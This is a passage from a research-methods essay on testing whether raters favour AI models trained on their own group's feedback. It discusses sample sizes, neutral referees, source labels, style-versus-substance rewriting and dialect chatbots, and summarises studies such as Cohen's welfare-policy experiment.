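| An own-group advantage of 0.16 | 98 per group | 196 |
| An own-group advantage of 0.08 | 392 per group | 784 |
| A change of 0.08 in the advantage between two label conditions | 784 per group in each condition | 3,136 |

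The last row is for a study that gives some raters one source label and other raters another (or none) to test whether the own-group advantage changes. Each condition's estimate of the advantage has its own sampling error, so detecting a change takes twice as many people per group in each condition as detecting a single advantage of the same size. With two groups and two conditions, the total is four times 784, or 3,136.

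Small studies can reliably detect only large effects. A crossed study with 20 raters per group, about the size of Chen and colleagues' final test, would have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage only if it were at least 0.35 points. Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do find. If the true advantage is 0.08 and a study has 98 raters per group, an estimate in favour of the own-group model must reach 0.11 to be significant, so anyone who reads only the significant results will overestimate the advantage.

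The calculation treats the prompts as fixed, so it shows whether raters have an own-group preference on those particular prompts. Most researchers want to know about prompts in general. If fit explains the preference, the advantage should be larger on prompts that divide the groups, so it could vary a lot. Suppose its standard deviation across prompts is 0.4 points and the study uses 100 prompts. The chance of detecting an average advantage of 0.08 with 392 raters per group then falls from 80% to about 37%. Even unlimited raters would raise it only to about 52%, because they would all judge the same 100 prompts. Spreading 1,000 prompts among the original raters would raise it to about 73%.

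Training feedback raises a similar question: how many raters from each group should judge each item for the results to fairly represent the target audience? The formula doesn't give this number, and Pandita and colleagues describe this as a critical open question.

### Whether anyone can be a neutral referee

Even a very large crossed study measures only the average of the two groups' preferences. To separate the two, researchers could ask a neutral referee which model is better. In the invented example, group A favoured its own model by 0.4 points and group B by 0.2. The table shows what different verdicts would imply.

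| Referee's verdict | Group A's own-group preference | Group B's own-group preference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models equally good | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Model A better by 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Model A better by 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A biased referee would therefore make one group look more partial and the other less. This would not change the average across the two groups, so a crossed study can establish that an own-group advantage exists without a referee. A study with ratings from only one group does need a referee, and a biased one could create the appearance of an own-group preference where none exists.

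People from a third group are an obvious choice. Researchers could ask for their own opinions or for vicarious ratings, which are predictions of how another group would judge something. Pandita and colleagues studied both kinds of rating for 2,338 YouTube comments on videos from American news channels, asking Democrats, Republicans and Independents which comments they found offensive and which they thought the other groups would. The next table compares the predictions with the target group's own ratings, using alpha within each group and a similar measure between groups.

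| Group whose judgement people predicted | Agreement within that group | Independents' predictions | Opposing party's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.176 | 0.183 | 0.140 |
| Republicans | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.127 |

Independents predicted each party's ratings about as well as the party's members agreed with one another, and better than the opposing party did. They are therefore plausible referees between Democrats and Republicans, but agreement was low throughout and most differences were no larger than random groups might produce. Pandita and colleagues also warn that most people may miss an insult aimed at a small group. If the group's members notice the insult and a referee doesn't, their justified preference for a model that avoids such insults will look like favouritism.

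Automated judges are cheaper, but they may not be neutral between groups. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, compared five such judges with 19 people from five African communities. The people scored AI-written, illustrated stories about living with diabetes from 0 to 100 for how well each story fitted the rater's own community. The correlation between a judge's scores and the community's ranged from 0.26 to 0.89.

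The judges' results varied much more between communities than between judges. All five did well on stories about the Luo of Kenya, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.89. On stories about the AmaXhosa of South Africa, the correlations were only 0.26 to 0.40, and none was significant after a correction for multiple tests. The two communities' raters agreed among themselves about equally well, so human disagreement doesn't explain the gap. The judges scored stories about the Xichangana community in Mozambique 35 to 45 points too high by the community's standards. Two judges scored stories about the Kikuyu of Kenya 14 to 16 points too low.

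If a judge adds 40 points to every Xichangana story, the error cancels out when researchers compare two models' stories about that community. A judge that misses mistakes causes a more serious problem. One Xichangana participant objected that the stories used a Portuguese verb form characteristic of Brazil, and an AmaXhosa participant noticed that a story treated a traditional dance as a food. Suppose model A avoids such mistakes and model B makes them, but the judge doesn't detect them. The judge will rate the models equally, and researchers who rely on its ratings will attribute the community's preference for model A to bias. Because each community rated only its own stories, Ochieng and colleagues' results don't show whether outsiders would have noticed the mistakes.

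*CuBEs* found a related weakness in its four automated judges. The best of them reached an agreement of 0.633 with the majority of human raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The judges agreed most with human raters in countries where those raters agreed with one another. They tended to apply a common view everywhere, and their verdicts varied less between countries than people's did. A judge like this is least reliable where cultures differ, which is also where a model that fits its group should have an advantage.

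The common view may be closer to one group's than another's. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested how well 23 openly available models predicted how offensive, polite or intimate people would find various texts. They compared each model's predicted spread of ratings with the real spread in each demographic group. Models given no information about the rater matched White, college-educated people best. They matched men and women about equally well, so the same judge might be reasonably neutral between models trained on women's and men's feedback but not between models trained on Black and White people's feedback.

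Telling the judge to answer as a member of a group doesn't reliably solve this. For models tuned to follow instructions, asking for a Black person's ratings made the predictions less like those of real Black raters. Similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.033 overall and by 0.074 for offensiveness. Black raters' offensiveness ratings were 0.052 above average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Real women's offensiveness ratings were almost exactly average, but asking for a woman's ratings raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

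These errors could produce a false own-group preference in a study that replaced people with simulated raters. If the instruction raised every rating equally, it would not affect the comparison between models. But a simulated group member might exaggerate the group's dislike of certain jokes, and one model might produce more of those jokes. The simulated raters would then strongly prefer the other model, even if real members hardly minded the jokes. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that such prompts are no substitute for recruiting people from the groups concerned.

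## Whether raters know or guess which model is theirs

A crossed study can show an own-group advantage but can't explain it. To find out how much of the advantage comes from raters' beliefs about the source, researchers can change those beliefs while keeping the answers identical. They usually do this with a source label, which tells raters, truly or falsely, whose feedback trained the model.

### Four ways to label the same answers

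In the invented example, groups A and B had an own-group advantage of 0.3 points. Suppose those raters saw true labels, and the researchers repeat the study with new raters who see the same answers under different labels. In this table, "answers" covers both substance and group style, and "label" means what raters believe about the source.

| Condition | What raters see | Own-group advantage | If the parts add up |
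|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | Each model under its own group's name | 0.30 | answers + label |
| No labels | The same answers without names | 0.18 | answers |
| Swapped labels | Each model under the other group's name | 0.06 | answers − label |
| Identical answers | One text, under either group's name | 0.12 (predicted) | label |

The advantage always refers to the model trained on a group's own feedback, regardless of its label. Without labels, the advantage is 0.18, which is due to the answers. True labels raise it to 0.30, so the label contributes 0.12.

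This subtraction assumes that the label adds the same amount whatever the answers are like. The swapped condition can test that assumption, but the other two can't, because any pair of results from them would fit it. If the label is worth 0.12, moving it to the other group's model should reduce the advantage from 0.18 to 0.06, as it does in this example.

If the swapped result had been 0.14 instead, the label's effect would be 0.12 when it supported the answers and only 0.04 when it opposed them. This could happen if raters didn't believe a "conservative" label on an answer that argued for higher taxes. The researcher would then have to report the effect separately for each condition. But a small difference between the two effects is easy to miss, because detecting it takes about three times as many raters as detecting an equally large difference between the true-label and no-label conditions.

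The identical-answers design is simpler. Some raters see a text under their own group's name, and different raters see the same text under the other group's name, since few people will knowingly give the same paragraph two different scores. Because the text is identical, any gap in scores beyond chance is an effect of the label. Averaging the gap over both groups removes any preference the groups share for one of the names. The design can't show how well the models fit their groups, because it removes the differences between the models' answers.

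### Welfare policies with the parties swapped

Political psychologists have used such designs for decades. Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, gave strongly partisan American students a made-up newspaper report about a welfare policy. The generous version paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child, with full medical insurance, for up to eight years. The stringent version paid $250 a month for at most a year and a half. Both were more extreme than any real American programme at the time. The report also stated that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of Republicans supported the policy, or the reverse.

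The students rated their support from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour). Each student saw only one version.

| | Generous, Democrats favour | Stringent, Republicans favour | Generous, Republicans favour | Stringent, Democrats favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal students | 5.22 | 2.55 | 3.75 | 5.70 |
| Conservative students | 2.38 | 4.86 | 6.13 | 3.00 |

We can analyse these scores like the ratings of two AI models by treating the generous policy as the liberals' own and the stringent one as the conservatives'. When each party backed its expected policy, liberals preferred the generous policy by 2.67 points and conservatives preferred the stringent one by 2.48, so the average preference for a group's own policy was about 2.58. When the parties were swapped, both groups preferred the other group's policy, and the average was −2.54. The effect of the party label is half the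 difference between these averages, or 2.56 points, and the effect of the policies themselves is half their sum, or 0.02.

Cohen also tested the policies without party labels in a second experiment, and the students did care about their content. Liberals rated the generous policy 4.75 and the stringent one 3.31, while an extra group of 13 conservatives rated them 3.17 and 4.57. Each group therefore preferred its own side's policy by about 1.4 points.

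These results fail the additivity check badly. A researcher with only the no-label and true-label conditions would attribute 1.42 points to the policies and 1.16 to the labels, and would predict a result of 0.26 with the labels swapped, but the actual figure was −2.54. Party labels mostly replaced the students' opinions of the policies instead of adding a bonus to them.

Some of this may be due to the scale, because support that is already high has little room to rise. Both sides also tended to be more favourable when a party backed a policy that went against its reputation. The calculation also combines separate small experiments, the first of which had 72 usable participants spread over eight combinations. But the reversal itself appeared again in later experiments. In the second, liberals preferred a stringent policy backed by Democrats to a generous one backed by Republicans, by 5.00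 to 3.20. In the third, conservatives who read both policies side by side preferred the stringent one without labels and the generous one when Republicans supported it.

The students didn't think the parties had influenced them. In the first experiment, they rated the importance of the policy's details at 5.71 out of 7 and the importance of "what the typical Democrat or Republican believes" at 3.25. Researchers who want to know whether a label affects ratings of an AI model therefore shouldn't rely on asking the raters.

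It is unclear how far this applies to AI models. Cohen recruited students with strong views on welfare. The reports gave both parties' positions, so the results could reflect loyalty to one party, dislike of the other, or both. A near-unanimous vote by a party's politicians is also a much stronger signal than a note that some of its supporters rated a chatbot's answers.

The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes more recent work by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, which found that people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy. Encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference. If the same is true of AI answers, a label should matter most when an answer is vague, and telling raters to concentrate won't remove the label's effect.

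### A chatbot that belongs to a party

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the AI case. In the study, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue, stated their position, and discussed it with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. For example, a Democrat who opposed the government's tariffs might talk to a Republican chatbot that also opposed them.

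The team mainly wanted to know whether these conversations changed how people felt about the two parties and how far apart they thought the parties were. The team also measured participants' satisfaction with the discussion and willingness to have similar ones in future, both on 5-point scales. The table compares each condition with the one in which a chatbot from the participant's own party agreed with them.

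| Chatbot | Satisfaction | Willingness to discuss again |
|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, agrees | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Other party, disagrees | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| Other party, disagrees (predicted by adding the first two rows) | −1.08 | −0.86 |

Satisfaction depended mostly on whether the chatbot agreed with the person. Averaged over the two parties, people were 0.62 points more satisfied with a chatbot that agreed, but only about 0.10 points more satisfied with one from their own party. The effect of party also depended on agreement. People were 0.28 points more satisfied with their own party's chatbot when it agreed, but 0.09 points less satisfied with it when it disagreed, although the second difference may be due to chance. This may be because people expect opposition from the other party and find it more annoying from their own.

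The pattern was nearly reversed for willingness to talk again. Party had an effect of about 0.6 points and agreement about 0.2, and the two effects were almost exactly additive. But this question was about discussions with the group that the chatbot represented, so people may have been expressing reluctance to talk to the other party's supporters, whatever they thought of the chatbot.

Satisfaction is fairly close to liking, but the reported outcomes don't include a rating of how good the chatbot's answers were. A "discussion quality" index scored the participants' own messages, for example on how fully they explained themselves. The researchers also told the chatbot to argue from a Democratic or a Republican perspective, which changed its wording, so the 0.28-point party effect could include a reaction to the arguments or the tone. Showing people the same transcript under two party names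 would isolate the effect of the label.

The experiment also suggests that raters may not believe swapped labels. Only 1,456 participants passed a check on whether they had perceived the chatbot as intended, and the effects on feelings about the parties were somewhat larger among them. People considered the chatbot less representative of its party when its opinion was unexpected. If raters don't believe a swapped label, the swapped condition will understate how much believing it would affect their ratings.

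### Interviewers who look like the applicant

People can infer an avatar's group from its face, without a written label. In *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026), a photorealistic avatar interviewed 215 people in Britain, Germany and the United States for an imaginary customer-support job. The avatar was male or female and Black or White, and it asked four questions and could respond to the answers. The researchers assigned avatars so that some participants matched theirs in both race and gender, some in only one, and some in neither. All four avatars used the same language model and voice settings.

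About 95% of participants identified the avatar's race and gender as the researchers intended, so most of them knew whether the interviewer resembled them. Resemblance made no detectable difference to trust, which averaged between 5.44 and 5.53 on a 7-point scale in all four conditions. Given the number of participants and the spread of their scores, the study could have missed an effect of up to about 0.3 points. The researchers suggest that the avatars' professional appearance may have outweighed their race and gender.

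Every participant then watched the avatar deliver the same rejection. The next table shows how fair they thought the outcome was, from 1 to 5.

| | Different gender | Same gender |
|---|---|---|
| Different race | 2.90 | 2.64 |
| Same race | 2.62 | 2.92 |

On average, sharing the avatar's race made no difference to scores (2.77 either way), and sharing its gender made almost none. If people favoured interviewers like themselves, scores should be higher in the "same" row and column. People who matched on exactly one characteristic thought the outcome less fair than people who matched on both or neither, which simple in-group favouritism doesn't predict. With a p-value of 0.03 and several outcomes tested, this result needs repeating before anyone bases a theory on it.

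The avatar's race did affect one judgement. When it differed from their own, participants were more inclined to think their ethnicity had influenced how the interviewer treated them (2.19 against 1.82 out of 5). People who know about discrimination in hiring have a reason to suspect it, so this isn't necessarily favouritism either. The setting also differs from a rating study, because the AI was judging the person. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that any visible sign of shared identity will raise a machine's scores.

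### What raters can tell without a label

Removing labels doesn't remove beliefs, because group cues in an answer can still suggest which side it came from.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare the political slant of unlabelled answers from 24 AI models on 30 political topics, and collected 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven.

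So people on both sides can detect a political slant in an answer without being told who made the model. They might do the same with models trained on liberals' and conservatives' feedback, if the models differed enough. A rater who notices a slant may not know whose feedback produced it, but thinking "this sounds like us" may be enough to make them rate the answer more generously.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later run of the study, using models available by late summer 2025, in which evaluators judged both slant and quality. Republicans rated the quality of Republican-slanted answers higher than Democrats did, and Democrats rated the quality of Democratic-slanted answers higher than Republicans did. This is an own-side advantage as the crossed design defines it, and it appeared without labels. Either fit or favouritism could explain it. The evaluators judged slant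 themselves, so some may also have called an answer slanted because they disliked it.

Democrats, Republicans and Independents all gave much higher scores to answers without a slant. If a study offered conservatives only a "conservative" and a "liberal" model, researchers could find a large own-group advantage and miss that conservatives would rather have neither. Including a model trained on both groups' feedback would prevent this. However, these were contentious questions with no agreed answer, and people may want less neutrality when they ask for personal advice.

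### Asking raters to guess

Because unlabelled answers can reveal their source, researchers should ask raters to guess whose feedback trained each model. This question should come after the last rating, because asking it earlier would make raters look for clues. Raters should also be able to answer "don't know". With two models, people who are guessing at random will be right about half the time. If many more than half are right, the models' answers contain group cues, and the "no label" condition partly works like the "true label" condition.

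The invented example shows how much this could matter. The true and swapped conditions alone imply that the answers are worth (0.30 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.18 and the label (0.30 − 0.06) / 2 = 0.12. Now imagine that 65% of the raters without labels guess right, 35% guess wrong, and a guess influences them as much as a label would. Right guesses add 0.12 and wrong ones subtract it, so the unlabelled advantage becomes:

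0.18 + 0.12 × (0.65 − 0.35) ≈ 0.22

Attributing all of the 0.22 to the answers would overstate their contribution by about a fifth. Most studies could not detect the excess of 0.04 by comparing conditions, but a guessing rate of 65% is easy to distinguish from 50%. A guess probably influences people less than a label does, so the excess would probably be even smaller.

If raters who guessed correctly which model was theirs show a much larger own-group preference than those who guessed wrong, that doesn't establish that belief about the source caused the difference, because raters may base their guesses on their preferences. Suppose belief has no effect on ratings, and 60% of raters prefer their own group's model by 1 point while 40% prefer the other by 1 point. If everyone guesses that the model they liked is theirs, the average own-group preference is +1 among those who guessed right and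 −1 among those who guessed wrong, a gap of 2 points that belief did nothing to cause.

Raters who correctly guess which model is theirs may also identify more strongly with their group and share more of its values. Asking people to guess before they rate wouldn't solve this problem, and it would draw attention to the groups.

A better approach is to have separate members of each group guess the source of every answer without rating any, so that a rater's liking for an answer can't influence the guess used to explain it. Researchers can then check whether the own-group advantage is larger on answers whose source is easy to guess. However, those answers probably also express the group's values most clearly, so we would expect a larger advantage on them even if raters had no loyalty to the group. Guesses can show that blinding failed, but randomly assigned labels give much better evidence of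 how raters' beliefs about the source affect their ratings.

### When a label is a good reason

A label can affect a rater's scores without any favouritism. An American preparing for a wedding in Japan can't easily tell whether an answer about gifts is right, so it would be sensible to trust a model trained on Japanese people's feedback. Suppose that model gets such questions right 90% of the time and another model 60% of the time, and that a rater would give 5 points to a right answer and 2 to a wrong one. A rater who can't check the answer should expect 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7 points from the first model and 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 from the second. The same text would therefore deserve a score 0.9 points higher under the Japanese label, even from a rater with no loyalty to Japan.

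The crossed design handles this example quite well. Japanese and American raters both have reason to trust the Japanese model about Japanese weddings. If the label raises both groups' scores for that model equally, the increase counts as a difference in the models' general quality and cancels out of the own-group advantage.

The effect of a label is harder to remove when raters take it as a sign of shared values. A conservative deciding whether to move away from an ageing parent might expect a model trained by conservatives to weigh family obligations much as they would, and a liberal has the same reason to trust a model trained by liberals. Cohen similarly argues, in the case of political parties, that people can safely assume that members of a group that matters to them have similar moral views, at least on issues relevant to the group. The label leads the two groups to trust different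 models, so its effect remains in the own-group advantage.

His final experiment suggests how this works. Liberal students read about a job-training programme, and some learned that Democrats opposed it. Average support was 3.67 in that group and 4.97 among the others. In written comments, 54% of those who knew that Democrats opposed the programme described it as more stringent than generous, for instance as offering only menial work, compared with 16% of the rest. Those who knew the party's position seem to have used it to fill in details that the report left unclear. This is reasonable up to a point, but it can also make people see faults that aren't there.

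Researchers can test whether raters are using a label as evidence by changing how much evidence it provides. Knowing whose feedback trained a model is little help in predicting whether it can convert miles into kilometres, so a label effect on that kind of question would suggest favouritism. Researchers could also show raters proof that an answer is correct, or give them each model's real accuracy record. If the label still raises scores, raters aren't using it to judge accuracy. They could still be using it to judge whether a model shares their values, which accuracy records don't measure, so results on questions about values will remain somewhat ambiguous.

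Even if the 0.12 points for the label reflect sensible trust, they don't support the argument that own-group preference shows successful alignment. When two groups of raters see identical answers, neither answer can suit them better, so the points measure what people expect from a model rather than what it gave them.

### False labels and raters who see through them

To swap labels, researchers have to lie to raters. Cohen made up his newspaper reports and told the students so afterwards. That may be acceptable for an imaginary welfare policy, but it is harder to justify for real medical or financial advice, which a rater might trust because of a false label and act on before learning the truth.

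Some designs avoid false statements. Two models will often give the same answer to a short question, especially if their groups agree about it. Researchers could collect these answers and show each rater one model's version under its true label, so that only the label differs between raters. This works only for prompts on which the models agree, where labels may matter less than on controversial ones. Researchers could also train one model on both groups' feedback, then tell some raters that liberals helped to train it and others that conservatives did. Both statements are true but incomplete, so an ethics committee might still ask the researchers to explain the omission to raters at the end.

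Raters who see one answer labelled "conservative" and another labelled "liberal" may also guess that the study is about bias. They may then favour their own side to oblige the researchers, or try to appear fair. Cohen reduced this risk by telling students that he was testing their memory of the news. Kim and colleagues gave each person only one chatbot, and argue that to distort the results, participants would have had to guess which comparison mattered and in which direction. They also cite evidence that telling people an experiment's purpose usually changes its effects very little.

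Researchers comparing AI models could likewise show each rater only one label. But they could then no longer compare two scores from the same person, so differences in how harshly people rate would add noise and the study would need more raters.

Removing people who become suspicious can create bias. When Cohen repeated his second experiment with both policies side by side, he replaced six participants for suspicion in the condition with swapped party labels and one in the condition without labels. The people who remained in the labelled condition were presumably more trusting and may also have been more willing to follow their party. Researchers should therefore report the results with suspicious raters included, and ask about suspicion in the same way in every condition.

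## Whether the preference follows substance or group style

In the invented example, the own-group advantage is still 0.18 points without labels, and it combines the effects of substance and group style. In the example of the ageing parent, model A might add warmth and a proverb about family to its advice, while model B puts the care homes in a numbered list. If raters in group A prefer model A's answer, they may want the advice, the warmth or the proverb.

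If people mainly want a familiar style, a developer could serve both groups with one model that offers a choice of tones. Changing the tone won't help if they want different advice.

### Rewriting every answer in one style

One way to separate substance from style is to rewrite both models' answers in the same style and show them to new raters. If the own-group advantage falls from 0.18 to 0.12, the remaining 0.12 appears to come from substance and the other 0.06 from style.

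This holds only if the rewriting preserves the meaning. A program asked for a neutral tone might easily change "Your mother will of course live with you" to "your mother could live with you", which no longer takes it for granted that she will. People from both groups should therefore compare the versions before anyone rates them, because each group may notice changes in meaning that the other misses.

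Rewriting can also make answers less clear in ways that checkers miss. To measure this, researchers can have the same program paraphrase each answer in its original style. If the advantage falls from 0.18 to 0.15 after this paraphrasing, then half of the 0.06 drop seen when the style was changed came from the rewriting itself, and the other half came from the change in style.

Researchers have tried the method on AI judges, which tend to favour their own answers. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote two models' answers in a humorous style. The models' bias towards their own answers shrank to 1.2% and 5.9%, or to 1.4% and 7.2% when the rewrite used an "attractive" style instead. The remaining bias may come from content, as the researchers suggest, or from traces of style that survived the rewriting.

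*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) uses a stricter procedure. A language model writes two responses around two given answers, and the responses must match word for word except for the answers. The procedure then includes a list of checks for any other differences and for phrasing the model invented. This works well when the answer is a name or a number, but it would be hard to apply to advice about a parent, where every sentence contains part of the substance.

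Matching answers on one obvious feature, such as length, isn't enough to rule out a preference for style. *Style over Substance* (2026) examined people's choices between AI-written descriptions of emotions and scored how well those choices could be predicted, with guessing scoring about 50. A simple program given only the name of the model that wrote each description scored 65.5, almost as high as a trained judge that read the text (66.5). A program given only the lengths scored 56.1. When the researchers kept only pairs of similar length, a program given both the lengths and the models still scored 64.4. Most of the link between people's choices and particular models was therefore unrelated to length. Some of it may have reflected quality, though, since one model may write better descriptions. Removing every trace of a model's style could remove some of that quality too.

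### Combining each group's substance with each group's style

A fuller design puts each model's advice into both groups' styles, which gives four versions of every answer. All four should go through the rewriting program, including the two that keep their original style. These invented scores are averages over both groups of raters:

| | In the rater's own group's style | In the other group's style |
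|---|---|---|
| Own group's substance | 3.84 | 3.78 |
| Other group's substance | 3.72 | 3.66 |

Changing the substance makes a difference of 0.12 points in either style, and changing the style makes a difference of 0.06 points with either substance. These add up to the 0.18-point difference between the top left and bottom right cells.

The effects of substance and style may not simply add together. Suppose the top right score were 3.72 and the bottom left 3.66. Matching the rater's style would then add 0.12 when the advice also suited the rater and nothing when it didn't. This could happen if a proverb about family pleased people only when they agreed with the advice that followed it. The average effects would still be 0.12 for substance and 0.06 for style, and rewriting everything in one group's style would still leave an average advantage of 0.12, so the difference would show only when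 all four scores were compared.

Detecting effects this small requires large studies. Under the earlier sample-size assumptions, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.18 to 0.12 takes about 1,400 raters per group in each condition, or about 5,600 people in total. Researchers could use fewer raters by showing each one some prompts in the original wording and others rewritten, because a rater's general liking for one model would then cancel out of the comparison.

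### Story morals from 14 cultures

*Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026), a study of the lessons people draw from stories, comes fairly close to the rewriting design. Wu and Piper took one novel from each of 14 language-country pairs, such as Portuguese and Brazil, and machine-translated a summary of each novel into all 14 languages. Three people wrote a moral for each version, for a total of 588. GPT-4o also wrote morals, instructed to answer as a native speaker who grew up in the country concerned.

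People from the same 14 backgrounds then read summaries of five of the stories and chose which of two morals better captured the lesson. The writer of each human moral came from either the reader's culture or another, and had written it for either that story or a different one. This gave four kinds of human moral, which can be paired in six ways. Comparing GPT-4o's morals with each of the four kinds brought the total to ten comparisons, with 210 choices in each and over 2,100 altogether.

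Readers might have preferred a moral written in their own language just because it sounded more natural than a translation. Wu and Piper therefore translated every moral into another language and then into the reader's. Like sham rewriting, this degrades all the texts equally.

Readers strongly preferred morals written for the story they were given. Wu and Piper also report a slight preference for morals from the reader's own culture, even when both morals were about the right story. But readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every condition, even when the human morals were written for the same story by people from their own culture.

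The preference for one's own culture is evidence that an own-group preference can exist without labels and persist after translation removes much of the original wording. This supports substance over style as the explanation, but some style remains because translated morals usually keep their bluntness and length. The estimate is also imprecise, since with 210 choices a 50–50 split has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and more if the same person's choices resemble one another.

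GPT-4o's success probably had little to do with cultural fit, because its morals for a given story were much more alike across languages than people's. Their average similarity was 0.68, compared with about 0.42 for people's morals, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. For one story, 12 of its 14 morals mentioned justice. Readers may have liked GPT-4o's morals because they were polished, or because they were general enough to suit almost anyone. Wu and Piper had also replaced about 12% of the human morals because they suspected AI had written them. If some of those were in fact well-written human morals, removing them would have helped GPT-4o.

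This study didn't test models trained on each culture's feedback. The writers showed how people in a culture interpret a story, whereas preference fine-tuning teaches a model which responses those people prefer, and the survey suggests that these can differ considerably. If a developer had trained 14 models on these readers' choices, all 14 might have moved towards GPT-4o's kind of moral, leaving raters little basis for preferring their own group's model.

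### One speaker in two languages

Linguists use the matched-guise method to hold content fixed while changing the style. Soukup, in *On matching speaker (dis)guises*, describes the pioneering experiment, which Wallace Lambert and three colleagues published in 1960. They translated a two-and-a-half-minute passage of philosophical French prose into English and recorded four bilingual men reading both versions. Listeners thought every recording came from a different person. If they judged the same man differently in French and in English, they were reacting to the language rather than to his voice or what he said. Harold Schiffman explains in his notes on the method that the speakers have to pass as native in both languages, or listeners may react to a foreign accent instead.

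The method transfers easily to AI because a chatbot can give the same answer in two dialects, but producing a convincing dialect is difficult. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) used a language model to translate 260 sentences into two Nigerian varieties of English, and two native speakers checked that the translations sounded authentic and kept their meaning. Even so, the researchers warn that the sentences reflect the model's representation of how Nigerians write.

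Keeping the meaning fixed also excludes differences in what groups talk about. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), which used the method to test how language models judge people, therefore included both translated pairs and texts with unrelated meanings.

Showing raters both versions together may also affect their preference. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the writers of tweets in standard and African American English, and the bias was stronger when the models saw both versions together. If people react similarly, asking them to choose between answers in two dialects will exaggerate how much dialect matters to someone who reads one answer at a time.

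### When a group rejects its own style

The largest experiment on whether speakers of a dialect prefer a chatbot that uses it found that they did not, which suggests that people don't simply like whatever sounds like their group. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 speakers of African American English (AAE) and 487 speakers of queer slang. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. A chatbot suggested answers in standard American English for one video and in the participant's own variety for the other. Participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves.

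The table gives the differences between the two assistants, in standard deviations, for the roughly 400 people in each group who recognised the style as intended. Positive numbers favour standard English, and asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting suggestions | 0.12* | 0.08 |
| Trust | 0.19* | −0.03 |
| Satisfaction | 0.20* | 0.07 |
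| Less frustration | 0.21* | 0.25* |
| Feeling of a social presence | −0.05 | −0.23* |
| Choice between the two | 0.44* | 0.01 |

AAE speakers clearly preferred standard English. Queer slang speakers were divided. The slang made the assistant feel more like company, but also more annoying. Some participants in both groups enjoyed the assistant's use of their own variety, while others found it mocking. One AAE speaker objected to an AI talking this way, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". No label identified the assistant's maker, but the dialect made this participant wonder, and the possibility that the maker wasn't Black counted against the assistant.

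These results don't show that dialect would reduce an own-group advantage, because Basoah and colleagues didn't ask outsiders to rate the same assistants. Suppose AAE speakers rate the AAE version 0.2 points below the standard one, and other Americans rate it 0.5 points below. Both groups would prefer the standard version, but style would still create an own-group advantage of (−0.2 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.15 points because AAE speakers dislike the AAE version less.

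Interviews help explain the rejection. Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Mimic People?*, asked 13 Black Americans to write gossip as if texting their best friend, then had ChatGPT continue it in the same voice. One participant compared the result to the Black characters in 1970s films and called it "almost disrespectful". Two others thought that AI should be able to use the dialect because this would make it more inclusive. Participants agreed more on wanting to be understood. Autocorrect kept changing their words, and several concluded that nobody had built these tools with them in mind. A model could fit these users better by understanding AAE while replying in standard English.

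The setting also matters. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, surveyed 104 Black Americans, who generally wanted standard English for formal tasks and the option to switch in casual ones. Another 228 people judged AAE passages written by language models and found them as authentic as real speech and neither mocking nor offensive, which seems to contradict the complaints about mockery. One likely reason is that these models had seen examples of real AAE. Another is that the judges didn't know whether a person or a program had written each passage, and people may accept wording from a person that would offend them from a machine.

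The quality of the imitation can also affect how raters judge a group's style. For *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025), three language models translated the chatbot's lines in 100 existing dialogues into mild, medium or strong AAE. Twelve students who regularly used AAE rated the standard version best on every characteristic, including trustworthiness and suitability for the role. The strong version did worst, but it also relied heavily on altered spellings and preserved the original meaning less well, so its low scores can't be attributed to dislike of the dialect alone. In a speech test, an African American voice speaking standard English outscored a standard American voice on every characteristic, although only eight people rated the recordings. A group can therefore favor one marker of its identity, such as voice, and reject another, such as written dialect.

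How people talk is also a poor guide to how they want a chatbot to talk to them. *DialectLLM* (2026) includes two versions of several English dialects, one for users' messages and one for an assistant's replies. When native speakers compared the two as replies, they chose the assistant's version 80.65% of the time and the users' version 4.23%. They often described the users' version as too informal.

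Dialect chatbots can reveal only so much about preference fine-tuning, because in these experiments researchers decided what a group's style was and imposed it. A model trained on feedback from speakers of African American English would learn whatever style they rewarded, which might well be standard English. Its group style could be less visible, such as how directly it gives advice or whether it recognises an expression without correcting it.

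### Whether style is part of fit

Suppose a careful experiment confirms that 0.06 points of the own-group advantage come from style. People can still disagree about what those points mean.

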